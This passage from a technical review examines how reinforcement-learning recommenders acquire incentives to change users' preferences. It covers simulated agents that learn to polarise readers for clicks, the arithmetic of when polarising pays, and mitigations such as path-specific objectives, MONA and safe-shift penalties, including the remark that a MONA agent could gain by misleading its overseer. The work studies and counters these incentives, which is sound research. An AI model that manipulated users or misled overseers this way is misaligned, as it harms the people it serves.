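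The trained agent then ran for 10,000 episodes with each type of reader. With left-wing readers, it tested their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the episode. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these readers seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the readers had become more likely to click on. With right-wing readers it did the reverse. The same sequence appeared for four types of reader that the agent had not encountered in training, and retraining produced the same policy with small variations.

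The agent showed the centrist no such sequence and instead followed that reader's initial preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence that the agent had identified whom it could influence. The result is a useful check, since an agent that used the same polarising strategy on everyone would have failed it. It is not evidence about real centrists, because the rule made simulated centrists impossible to influence.

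### When polarising pays

The update rule is simple enough to work out when an ideal agent should polarise. Let $q$ be the reader's current probability of clicking on an article from their own side and $r$ the probability for the opposing side. With $n$ articles left to show, showing only the reader's own side earns $nq$ clicks on average. Showing one opposing article first earns $r$, then raises each later click probability by an average factor of 1.055, for a total of $r + 1.055\,q\,(n-1)$. Ignoring the ceiling and the slight discount, the opposing article pays when

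$$n - 1 > \frac{q - r}{0.055\,q} \approx 18.2\left(1 - \frac{r}{q}\right)$$

For the strong left reader, $r/q$ is 0.25, so at least 14 articles must follow the opposing one. For the moderate left reader, 13 are enough. If a reader never clicks on the other side's articles, 19 must follow.

An agent that knew from the start which reader it faced could do better still by opening with a block of opposing articles. These totals apply the average factor at each step:

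| Reader | Expected clicks, own side only | Best opening block | Expected clicks with that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 12.0 | 11 right-wing articles | 14.8 |
| Moderate left | 9.0 | 14 right-wing articles | 11.6 |

The strong left reader's block is shorter because by then the click probability is about 0.72, close to the ceiling. The trained agent had to identify the reader, which left less time to polarise, and its polarising phase was shorter than these ideal blocks.

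The same arithmetic shows that the diagram alone can't establish that tampering is learnable. Shortening the episode to ten articles doesn't change the diagram, but showing a strong left reader an opposing article now loses clicks. The agent then has no instrumental goal to polarise, so tampering isn't learnable by Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition. Whether it is learnable depends on how far one recommendation moves a person and how many later rewards the training counts. With an average factor of 1.001 instead of 1.055, about 750 articles would have to follow the opposing one to make up for the lost clicks. A regular user of a short-video feed can see that many items, but most of the deployed systems described earlier count reward over one session, so they would rarely credit the first recommendation with the result.

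The polarising sequence also depends on the rule that opposing articles make readers more extreme. If they made readers more moderate, the agent would lose clicks by showing them. The evidence on real people is mixed. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) contrasts the finding of Bail and colleagues with an experiment by Levy (2021). Levy encouraged Facebook users to follow partisan outlets and found that exposure to opposing views reduced hostility towards the other side. Both findings may hold, because hostility is different from disagreement on issues.

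### The missing comparison policy

Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition of exploitation requires $\pi'$, the policy learned in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences, but they never trained it. Instead, they compared their agent with random recommendations and with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then always picks the source with the most clicks per article so far. They inferred exploitation from the learned policy's pattern of recommendations, because the immediate rewards don't justify showing a left-wing reader a long run of right-wing articles.

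That inference is convincing for the middle of the episode. With the link cut, the only reason to show such articles would be to learn about the reader, and the agent has already spent a quarter of the episode doing that. The opening is harder to classify, because testing right-wing readers with left-wing articles also polarises them. An agent trained without the link would need to test its readers too, so only a direct comparison could show which early recommendations were due to the incentive. In this simulation, researchers could make that comparison by just setting the polarising factor to 1 and training again.

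The simple rule scored about as well as the trained agent. Evans and Kasirzadeh find this worrying because training kept producing the unsafe policy even though a safer one scored nearly as well. But the simple rule can't serve as $\pi'$, because polarised readers raise its score too. Its ten random choices include about three opposing articles, enough to raise a strong left reader's click probability from 0.40 to about 0.48. If it then correctly picks the left-wing source, it gets about 11.7 clicks in 30 articles, compared with 10 if the link were cut. Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that such a policy may make a few polarising recommendations by chance, but they don't report how much those recommendations add to its score.

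Even if $\pi'$ were available, the definition would be hard to use as a measure, because a single different choice in a single state counts as exploitation. The agent might have to act on any of about 1.6 million possible records in the simulation, but it rarely encounters most of them, so two runs of the *same* training are likely to disagree on some. A practical version would train several policies with the link and several without, then compare how often they disagree in the situations users actually reach.

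A policy can also differ from $\pi'$ for good reasons. Suppose the gardener loses interest after five similar videos in a row, and a feed changes the subject after four to avoid this. The policy $\pi'$ would keep showing similar videos, because repetition never tires her in a world where recommendations can't affect her interests. The feed that changes the subject therefore meets the definition of exploitation, because $\theta$ covers every interest a recommendation can change and the definition doesn't distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones.

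### Similar clicks, different readers

Sparr's master's thesis extends the simulation and shows why such a comparison is necessary. Each reader has a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and articles fall into seven political categories. An article close to a reader's belief moves the belief towards the article's position, while a distant one moves it away. Readers who see too many articles they dislike eventually leave.

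Sparr trained neural Q-learning agents with three rewards. One counted every click, one counted only clicks on far-left and far-right articles, and one counted only clicks on articles near the centre. He tested them on the same 1,000 simulated readers, alongside random recommendations and a rule that samples for 25 steps and then shows the category with the highest click rate.

| Recommender | Share of articles clicked | Share of readers who left |
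|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Simple rule | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Agent, all clicks | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Agent, extreme clicks only | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Agent, moderate clicks only | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The agent rewarded for extreme clicks drove readers to both ends of the scale, but its click rate was within 0.01 of the ordinary-reward agent's, so no one could have told the two apart by click rate alone.

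Sparr calls the ordinary agent the "no manipulation" agent because its reward doesn't favour any belief. But according to Evans and Kasirzadeh's diagram, it can still gain reward by changing its readers' beliefs, and it did change them, gathering readers around −0.5 and 0.25. The simple rule, which doesn't plan, condensed readers into seven narrow groups. Sparr didn't train an agent on readers with fixed beliefs, so the thesis can't show how much of the ordinary agent's effect came from its incentive.

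### Paying for one route and not the other

Evans and Kasirzadeh considered using solutions from research on *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. They concluded that these solutions don't work for recommender systems, because they require the protected variable to have no direct effect on the next state, and preferences affect clicks. The path-specific approach of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this problem because it keeps the arrow from preferences to clicks. When it calculates reward for training, it removes the arrows through which recommendations affect preferences.

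Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into an ordinary part, $S$, and a *delicate* part, $Z$. A part is delicate if designers can't easily write down a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. They give political beliefs as an example, since it might be wrong for a company to rank beliefs even if it could. The method aims to leave the agent with no incentive to control $Z$ in any direction, so it does not require a ranking.

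For each action $a$ the designer also chooses a default action $\bar a$. The *path-specific objective* scores $a$ by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under the default:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a,\; Z_{\bar a})\,\right]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course $Z$ takes under the default. The ordinary objective uses $Z_a$, the course $Z$ takes under the action.

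The gardener example shows how this splits the reward. Her ten videos earned 5.0 if all were about gardening and 5.6 if all were about football. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat a whole plan as one action and use all gardening videos as the default. Under that default, her preferences stay at (1, 0), and football would earn 0 with those preferences.

| Route | Calculation | Effect on reward |
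|---|---|---|
| Through what she sees, preferences as under the default | 0 − 5.0 | −5.0 |
| Through the change in her preferences | 5.6 − 0 | +5.6 |
| Both routes together | 5.6 − 5.0 | +0.6 |

Ordinary training rewards the total, so it favours football by 0.6. The path-specific objective counts only the −5.0, so it favours gardening by 5.0. The 5.6 in the middle row measures how much the football plan depends on changing her, which the total does not show.

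The objective doesn't reward keeping her the same. If her daughter's football team would have moved her to (0.8, 0.6) anyway, that change is part of the default course. A football video is then worth 0.6 to her and a gardening video 0.4, so the agent switches to football.

### Choosing the default

The score depends on how the designer assumes users' preferences would develop by default, and Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose this assumption. The most principled is to choose a trustworthy policy and simulate how preferences would develop under it. If the system is too complicated for that, the designer can write a rule for how preferences usually develop from their current state. The crudest option is to assume that preferences stay fixed, which works if they change little over the period. In each case, the assumed course must not depend on the action under evaluation,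 even indirectly, or the system will again have an incentive to change users' preferences.

Several older proposals are special cases. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggested learning a model of a person's preferences, freezing it and using it to reward the recommender, which is the freezing option. Farquhar and colleagues also treat Krueger and colleagues' context swapping as a rough version of the trusted-policy option, in which the other copies of the environment supply the default. Unlike a proper default, those copies don't restart from the user's present condition at each decision.

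The later MONA method removes more of the agent's incentives than the path-specific objective does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval. A recommender trained with MONA would have no incentive to change users' later preferences, but it would also have no incentive to earn their loyalty unless the overseer's approval took future loyalty into account. It could still gain by misleading the overseer. The path-specific objective allows long-term planning for everything outside the delicate part of the state, but the designer must specify which part is delicate.

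### A blocked path and a news site

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their objective in a small simulated world where an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. The person's position is the delicate part of the state. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective, which is calculated as if the person always stayed on the path, takes the long route. On a separate score that subtracts 11 for a push, which neither agent saw in training, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

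In a further test, the path-specific agent acted at random one time in ten, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. When that happened, it took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43, and it averaged 0.9 under the scoring that penalizes pushes. An agent that still avoided the short way would have scored lower, because it would have taken the penalty for the accident without gaining anything from the open path.

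The second test used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based selection had increased drift. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as ordinary, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. They changed only the score used to select between recommenders. Each recommender still learned from the clicks it received, but its score counted the clicks it would have received if readers' interests had followed a default course.

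They tried all three kinds of default: interests frozen at their initial values, interests as they would develop under random recommendations, and a rule under which each reader's favourite topic gains slightly at every step. All three reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with random recommendations reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary training, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and the calculation added less than 15 percent to training time. This is a good result for a small change to the selection step, but it comes from a simulation in which the designers knew exactly how recommendations affect interests.

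### Shifts without a motive

Interests on the simulated site still drifted, because removing the incentive to change users doesn't remove undirected effects on them. The system is then safe only if those effects are harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and face influences from many directions. But they also say that stability is hard to prove and could fail. For example, the article that best fits someone's current view of the world may also radicalise them, and it will still be shown if articles are chosen only to get clicks.

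Suppose the gardener begins at (0.8, 0.6), where football videos are worth more to her than gardening ones, and each video strengthens her interest in its topic. A long-horizon policy shows her football every time, and so does a policy trained with the link cut, because football is her favourite either way. This is not exploitation under Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition, and the path-specific objective allows it. Her preferences may still end at (0, 1), a cosine distance of 0.4 from where they started, with her interest in gardening gone.

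*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* models this loop for matrix factorisation, the standard method mentioned earlier. In the model, users drift towards what the system recommends and the system adapts to their new preferences, so each reinforces the other. The paper also reports a remedy that limits exposure directly, without changing incentives. On a large video platform, showing people less potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2 percent.

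The benefit of removing the incentive to change users depends on how their preferences change. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, showing readers their own side's articles does not change their views, so an agent without the incentive would polarise them only while trying out articles to learn which side they were on. On Krueger and colleagues' site, serving readers' existing tastes changes those tastes, so removing the incentive achieves less.

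Evans and Kasirzadeh's readers still change substantially when articles are chosen at random. By the same update rule, 30 random articles would raise a strong left reader's click probability from 0.40 to roughly 0.67, compared with 0.72 under the ideal polarising plan. The random feed leaves the reader almost as polarised, even though it has no incentive to do so. The cut-link comparison is therefore better suited to detecting an incentive to influence users than to measuring harm, and a designer who relies on it also needs to estimate how far users moved.

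Freezing preferences at their *current* value for each decision makes accidental changes harder to contain, because the agent accepts any past change as given, including one it caused. A feed that accidentally turns the gardener towards football will then serve her football. Several accidents in the same direction could add up to a large shift, even though no single decision was meant to cause it. Freezing preferences at their *initial* value prevents this, but then training gives the agent no credit for serving tastes that users have developed on their own.

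### Cutting the link for real people

In a simulation, a designer can stop recommendations from affecting preferences by editing a line of code, but a platform can't recruit people whose tastes aren't affected by what they watch. It can run experiments on real users, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects that extend beyond one step.

Suppose the gardener clicks on a football video. The click affects later reward directly, because it informs the next recommendation, and it also accompanies a change in her interests. To score the video, the designer needs the later reward in a world where the click informed the next recommendation but her interests developed as if she had never seen the video. No group in an experiment can be in both conditions at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that further assumptions about independence can make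 this reward possible to estimate, and that a designer can safely make them in a simulator, though they may not hold for real people.

The designer therefore needs a user model that separates preferences from behaviour. Some industrial simulators seem to do this only partly. The one that trained Pinterest's RecoMind kept its summary of the user's interests fixed throughout a session, which resembles the freezing option. But it predicted the simulated user's new responses from their recent ones, which still changed. If it learned from real logs that people who watch three football videos usually watch a fourth, the prediction combines people who always liked football with people who came to like it by watching the three videos. Freezing the summary leaves both groups in the prediction, so the agent can still earn reward for turning users into football fans.

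To cut the link properly, the designer would have to know how much of that fourth view comes from each group. Evans and Kasirzadeh's test requires the same knowledge, because training $\pi'$ means building a world where the three videos can reveal a taste for football but can't create one. A designer who could build that world would already have a model of how recommendations change preferences, and could use it to predict those changes.

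## Predicting preference shifts from interaction logs

Carroll and colleagues tried to learn such a model from the records platforms already keep of the slates they showed and the items people chose. A designer could then test a new policy on the model before deploying it to users. This method learns the rules of preference change from data, whereas researchers wrote them by hand in the simulations described so far. The designer still has to supply the choice model, which is the rule that links preferences to clicks.

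### From preferences to clicks

People don't always pick the item they value most, so a choice model gives each item on a slate a probability. Carroll and colleagues use the *conditional logit* model. If $x^T u_t$ is the value of item $x$ to a user with preferences $u_t$, the probability that she picks $x$ from slate $s_t$ is

$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) = \frac{e^{\beta\, x^T u_t}}{\sum_{y \in s_t} e^{\beta\, y^T u_t}}$$

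The number $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks the items she values more. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and at a large $\beta$ she almost always picks the item she values most.

Suppose a slate offers the gardener one weak gardening video, (0.5, 0), and one strong football video, (0, 1). With preferences (1, 0), she values them at 0.5 and 0. If $\beta$ is 1, she picks football with probability $1/(e^{0.5} + 1)$, or 0.38. After her preferences shift to (0.6, 0.8), she values the videos at 0.3 and 0.8, and the probability rises to 0.62. If $\beta$ is 4, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88, so the same shift is much easier to detect in the clicks of a more consistent user.

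Clicks also depend on the slate. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a slate is a mix of item types, and the formula multiplies each type's term by its share of the mix. If three quarters of the slate is football, the gardener with her original preferences and a $\beta$ of 1 picks football 65 percent of the time. That is more often than she would pick it from an even slate after her shift, so a count of football clicks is weak evidence of her preferences without a record of what the feed offered.

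### Training on choices instead of preferences

The user model is a small transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. It takes the user's slates and choices so far and outputs a *belief* about her preferences at the next step, meaning a probability for each set of preferences she might have.

Logs don't contain preferences, so nobody can tell the network directly whether its belief is right. Instead, the choice model converts the belief into a prediction of her next choice, which the log does contain:

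$$P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\; P(u \mid \text{history})$$

If the network gives a probability of 0.7 to (1, 0) and 0.3 to (0.6, 0.8), the predicted chance that she picks football from the even slate is 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.62, or about 0.45. If she does pick football, training adjusts the network to give that choice a higher probability. The choice model stays fixed, so training can only do this by moving the belief towards preferences that favour football. To predict later choices well over thousands of histories, the network also has to capture how slates change people's preferences.

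Carroll and colleagues fix the choice model in advance because they doubt that an algorithm could learn both it and the rules of preference change. The standard algorithm for learning them together, Baum–Welch, assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions, and they expect neither to hold for people. A designer could avoid choice models by predicting only behaviour and measuring how it shifts, but this measure would not separate a change in taste from a change in what the feed offers.

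### Simulating a policy that has never run

To predict what a new policy would do to a user, the designer starts from her logged history and repeats these steps:

1. The network produces a belief about her next preferences.
2. The new policy picks a slate, based on the same history.
3. The choice model gives each item on the slate a probability, and the simulation draws one item at random.
4. The simulation adds the slate and the choice to her history.

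The designer runs this loop up to the chosen horizon many times and averages the beliefs at each step. A single run isn't enough, because one chance click on football can change every slate that follows. Averaging over users as well gives a forecast for the whole population.

The forecast starts from current users, whom earlier policies have already influenced for years. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained two more networks to estimate how the same people would have developed under another policy from the beginning. The first uses later choices to infer a belief about the user's initial preferences, and the second simulates forward from that belief. This method loses information because the first network recovers only preferences, while other parts of a person's state may also affect how they change.

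### Simulated users with two places to drift

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because the test requires knowing users' true preferences. They represented preferences and items as points on a circle, which they divided into 36 bins of 10 degrees. An item's value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 on the opposite side. Users' preferences began near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

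These users' preferences change according to an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. After each slate, users expect future slates to exaggerate its mix of items. The simulation cubes each item type's share and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a user who sees 60 percent football and 40 percent gardening expects 77 percent football. Users then tend to adopt preferences that would serve them well in the feed they expect. When they judge the choices they would make with new preferences, they give their current preferences a weight of 0.9 and the new ones a weight of 0.1.

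Carroll and colleagues also made $\beta$ depend on where a user is on the circle. It has one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270. If a slate contains every type of item equally, the formula gives an average value per choice of about 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and 0.86 for a user at 270. Users drift towards both places because they choose more consistently there and so get more from the feed. Under random recommendations most of them drift towards 80 degrees, but a policy that maximises engagement gains by moving them to 270. The researchers chose this setup so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they note that not all real settings will have that property.

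### Checking predictions against an oracle

Carroll and colleagues used 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each, 7,500 to train the networks and 2,500 for evaluation. They compared the learned model with an *oracle* that uses the true rules for how users' preferences change and how users choose but, like the learned model, takes only slates and clicks as input.

The oracle keeps a probability for every state the user could be in. After each choice, it raises the probability of states that made the choice likely, then uses the true rules to work out where each state leads. Suppose it assigns equal probability to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) for the gardener, with a $\beta$ of 1. If she picks football from the even slate, the probability of (0.6, 0.8) rises only from 0.50 to 0.62, so one click provides little information even to an observer who knows all the rules. No method can be expected to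 do better than the oracle with the same data, so the oracle's error shows how much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

On the held-out histories, the learned model predicted users' next preferences almost as well as the oracle. It also did so when Carroll and colleagues gave it a choice model with the wrong curve for how $\beta$ varies around the circle. Larger errors in the curve made these predictions worse and also raised the error in predicting choices. A real platform can observe choices, so a designer could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts them best.

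This test covers only one kind of error in the assumed model, because that model still had the logit form. A real user might click whatever comes first, or nothing at all. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate, although Carroll and colleagues point out that adding a "none" option would fix this.

They then tested the method on a policy that had not produced the training data. They generated 1,000 simulated histories under random recommendations, each starting with no past clicks. The predicted spread of preferences at each step looked similar to the true spread among 1,000 users.

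This test was easier than it sounds because the training data already included many users in nearly the situation the network had to predict. In half of the logged histories, the old policy showed the random recommender's slate 80 percent of the time. About one in nine of those histories should therefore contain only that slate, or roughly 400 of the 7,500 training histories.

Predicting how the same individuals' preferences would have developed under random recommendations was harder, and the results were somewhat worse. Carroll and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the estimated initial preferences and partly to the change in recommendation policy.

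### Different shifts behind the same clicks

In the simulation, the researchers could check estimated preferences against true ones. A platform can check only predicted clicks, and very different changes in preferences can produce the same clicks. Suppose a group of gardeners with a $\beta$ of 1 used to pick football from the even slate 38 percent of the time, and now they pick it 45 percent of the time. Each row of this table explains the increase, and the last column gives the average cosine distance from where they started:

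| Explanation | Preferences now | $\beta$ | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in ten became football fans | 70% at (1, 0), 30% at (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.12 |
| Everyone's tastes moved slightly | all at (0.96, 0.28) | 1 | 0.04 |
| They choose more carelessly | all at (1, 0) | 0.39 | 0 |

A drift measure could therefore show a large shift, a small one or none from the same clicks. Choices from other slates would help to distinguish these cases, but sometimes only a little. Given a strong and a weak football video, (0, 1) and (0, 0.5), the first two groups both pick the strong one 53 percent of the time and the third picks it 50 percent. Following individuals helps more, because if only some gardeners became fans, those who pick football once are more likely to pick it again. But this is less reliable when preferences can also change between choices.

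The length of the preference vector causes a similar problem. *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) describes a simulator that uses the same logit rule but divides values by a temperature $T$, which plays the role of $1/\beta$. Doubling every number in a user's preferences and doubling $T$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from clicks whether the user became keener or just more consistent. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length at 1, so their method can't represent growing keenness.

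They acknowledge that several beliefs about preferences can fit the same choices. In their tests, requiring the belief to be a blend of four smooth bumps on the circle was enough to resolve this ambiguity. They could check this because they knew the true preferences. For real users, an unsuitable restriction might go unnoticed as long as the model predicted clicks well.

Errors in measured preferences can also favour some groups over others. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a recommender that is designed to give each person the content they prefer but receives only a noisy signal of their taste. The model has two tastes, one of which is held by a minority. If the noise affects both groups symmetrically, the recommender never shows minority content more often than the minority's share of the population. Suppose the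 minority is 20 percent of the population, the two groups' average signals are 1 apart, and the noise is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.5, minority content makes up about 16 percent of recommendations under Haupt's decision rule. With a standard deviation of 1, it makes up only 6 percent, because the recommender relies more on what most people like.

Asymmetric noise can have the opposite effect. If the minority makes up 20 percent of users, and all of them send the same signal as a quarter of the majority, that signal is equally likely to come from either group. A recommender that shows minority content whenever the two groups are equally likely will show it 40 percent of the time, twice the minority's share, which Haupt proves is the maximum.

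People's tastes never change in this model, but the same reliance on the majority can create false shifts in an influence measure. When the platform has few clicks from a user with unusual tastes, a sensible estimate of her tastes is close to the majority's. As clicks accumulate, the estimate moves towards her real tastes, and she appears to have changed. These apparent shifts cancel out across the whole population if the beliefs are well calibrated, but they don't cancel out within the minority. A platform looking for harm to small groups could therefore mistake improvements in its estimates for changes in those groups' preferences.

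### Histories that the logs don't contain

A new policy may also lead users into situations that no logged user has been in. Carroll and colleagues hope that platforms' logs will cover enough of these situations, because the logs usually come from many different policies. Half of their own data came from near-random slates, and half from slates that each concentrated on one randomly chosen direction. None of it resembles a sustained effort to move users to one place. In the half with concentrated slates, the chance that all ten slates point within 30 degrees of 270 degrees is less than one in ten million.

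The network could still do well in this simulation because a user's next preferences depend only on the current ones and the latest slate. A network that has learned the effect of one slate can therefore apply it ten times in a row. Real people may tire of the tenth football video or start to distrust the feed, and a log without such sequences can't show when that happens. Even in the simulation, the model's predictions made the policy that pushed users hardest look safer than it was.

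Logs can also leave out tastes that people already have. If a recommender underestimates someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows them that topic, so their clicks rarely correct the estimate. Luo and colleagues argue that the "sleep reminder" campaign interrupted this loop by ranking celebrities' reminder videos higher, at most once per user. About 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

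A user model trained on logs from before the campaign would have had little evidence of users' taste for celebrity content. Because the platform randomly chose which users got the boost, its data can show that the boost caused the later rise in viewing. A platform could use small random changes like this to fill gaps in its logs before relying on a user model, although these wouldn't show the effects of a long, deliberate push.

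### Language models as simulated users

Many researchers now use large language models as simulated users instead of training a network on one platform's logs. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) prompts the model with a profile, a list of recent selections and a slate, and has it select one item or none. This removes the need for a choice formula and lets simulated users ignore a slate. But the prompt also instructs the model to make decisions consistent with the persona and its previous interactions, which may suppress the preference shifts that an influence measure is meant to detect.

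*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders built from AI agents, proposes judging simulators partly by whether they match real distributions and causal responses. Causal responses matter more for predicting influence, because a simulator could reproduce last month's clicks and still be wrong about how people would react to a different feed. Most of the available evidence is about how well simulators match past behaviour, and they often match even that poorly.

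*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison. It tests how well 11 language models predict behaviour such as likes, viewing time and purchases from a user's profile and history. The data cover three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, or 2.12 million interactions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 on the paper's overall scale. Three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks, so prediction is hard for people too. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

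Real users responded positively to fewer than 10 percent of items, and models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash systematically overestimated engagement by 40 to 60 percent. The simulated users were also too alike. The variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people for real users, but 0.7 to 0.87 times for simulated users. A simulation with such similar users could miss a policy's strong effect on a small group with unusual tastes.

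Chen and colleagues also compared how interests change over time. They measured drift as the share of topics from two consecutive days that appear on only one of them. A user who goes from gardening, football and cooking to gardening and music has a drift of 0.75, because three of the four topics appear on only one day. Real users averaged 0.63 per day, compared with 0.17 in LoCoMo, a synthetic dataset made to test long-term memory. The gap is hard to interpret because LoCoMo's users weren't using a video feed and because a change in daily topics doesn't necessarily mean a change in taste.

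Matching individual choices also seems difficult in other settings. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) describes a simulator designed around psychological traits. On film data, the correlation between how often real and simulated users interacted with each item was only 0.12 to 0.19 across five recommenders, though the match was better for magazine subscriptions. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared people's first clicks in usability studies with a language model's and found the model's clicks unreliable and too uniform. In the logit model, such simulated users would have too high a $\beta$. Consistent users bring the most engagement in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, so this error could misstate how much a policy gains by shifting users' preferences.

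*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated and real customers' reactions to persuasion, which is closer to what measuring influence requires. The data came from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, a language model received the real exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

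The simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 higher for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 percent of messages, compared with 13.5 percent for simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75 percent of simulated customers seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 45 percent of real ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error to a fifth, but mostly by making the simulated buyers too reluctant, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. The result comes from one company and one author, though it held with another simulator and another rating model. If it also applies to feeds, a designer who tests a policy on simulated users would overestimate how easily it can persuade people who would have resisted or left.

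Comparing simulations with past experiments on real users could detect errors like this. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated interactions with real A/B tests that gave users different versions of a food recommender. This checks whether simulated users distinguish between the versions as real users do. But the tests recorded engagement, so a simulator could pass and still be wrong about how each version changed people's tastes.

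## Scoring shifts against a safe baseline and penalising them in training

A user model lets a designer predict how a new policy would change people's preferences, but the designer still has to decide which changes should count against the policy. Carroll and colleagues ask the designer to name some shifts that are unlikely to do much harm, called *safe shifts*, rather than to define harmful ones. They then measure how far the shifts a policy causes depart from these. A large departure is a reason to investigate the policy before deployment. They also penalise these departures in training by subtracting them from the policy's reward.

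This approach is deliberately cautious and flags some harmless shifts, because nobody can list every safe one. If the gardener discovers football through her feed and is delighted with it, her new taste still counts as a departure from the safe baseline.

### Initial and natural preferences

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, so any later change counts as a departure. They call this very crude, because people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the feed.

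The second baseline is meant to allow for such changes. It is based on an imaginary user who knows everything on the platform, can take it all in, and has full control over how her preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one who sees random recommendations, which at least stops the system from selecting what she sees. They call the resulting changes *natural preference shifts* and treat them as an approximation of the changes that would occur without a recommender.

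Training requires both baselines for each simulated user at every step. The networks described earlier infer a user's initial preferences from her history, then predict what those preferences would have become by that step under random slates. In the simulation, a random slate always contains equal shares of every type of item, so the researchers could train a network to predict the natural preferences at any step directly, without simulating each choice along the way.

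### Valuing the same items twice

To compare a policy with a baseline, Carroll and colleagues take the items that users pick under the policy and value each one twice. If $x_t^\pi$ is the item a user picks at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, $u_t^\pi$ is her preferences at that step and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is her preferences under the safe shift, the score is

$$D = \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u_t^\pi \cdot x_t^\pi\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_t^{\text{safe}} \cdot x_t^\pi\big] \Big)$$

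The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the first term is the item's value to her now. The second is the value the same item would have if her preferences had followed the safe course. The expectations average over randomness in the slates, her choices and both courses of preferences.

Suppose a feed has moved the gardener to (0.6, 0.8) and the safe course would have left her at (1, 0). Her contribution to $D$ at one step depends on what she picks:

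| Item she picks | Value with induced preferences | Value with safe preferences | Contribution to $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gardening, (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| A mixture, (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Her preferences have moved equally far in every row, but $D$ roughly measures how much that shift raises the value of what the feed serves afterwards. It is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because a distance is never negative and is zero only between identical things. In the ten-video football plan from earlier sections, the first three videos contribute nothing and the other seven contribute 0.8 each, so $D$ is 5.6. The path-specific calculation also gave 5.6 as the part due to the change in her preferences.

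This makes $D$ good at detecting the shifts that long-horizon training favours, which make users value what they are about to see. $D$ misses other shifts. If the feed puts the gardener off cooking and never shows her a cooking video, $D$ stays at zero. Negative and positive contributions can also cancel. After her shift towards football, two gardening picks offset one football pick, so a mixed feed could score zero while she remains at a cosine distance of 0.4 from her baseline.

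Unlike cosine distance, $D$ can measure growing enthusiasm, although enthusiasm can't grow in the simulation because the preference vectors have a fixed length. If the gardener's preferences went from (1, 0) to (3, 0), each pick of the gardening item (1, 0) would add 2 to $D$.

### From penalties to a weighted sum

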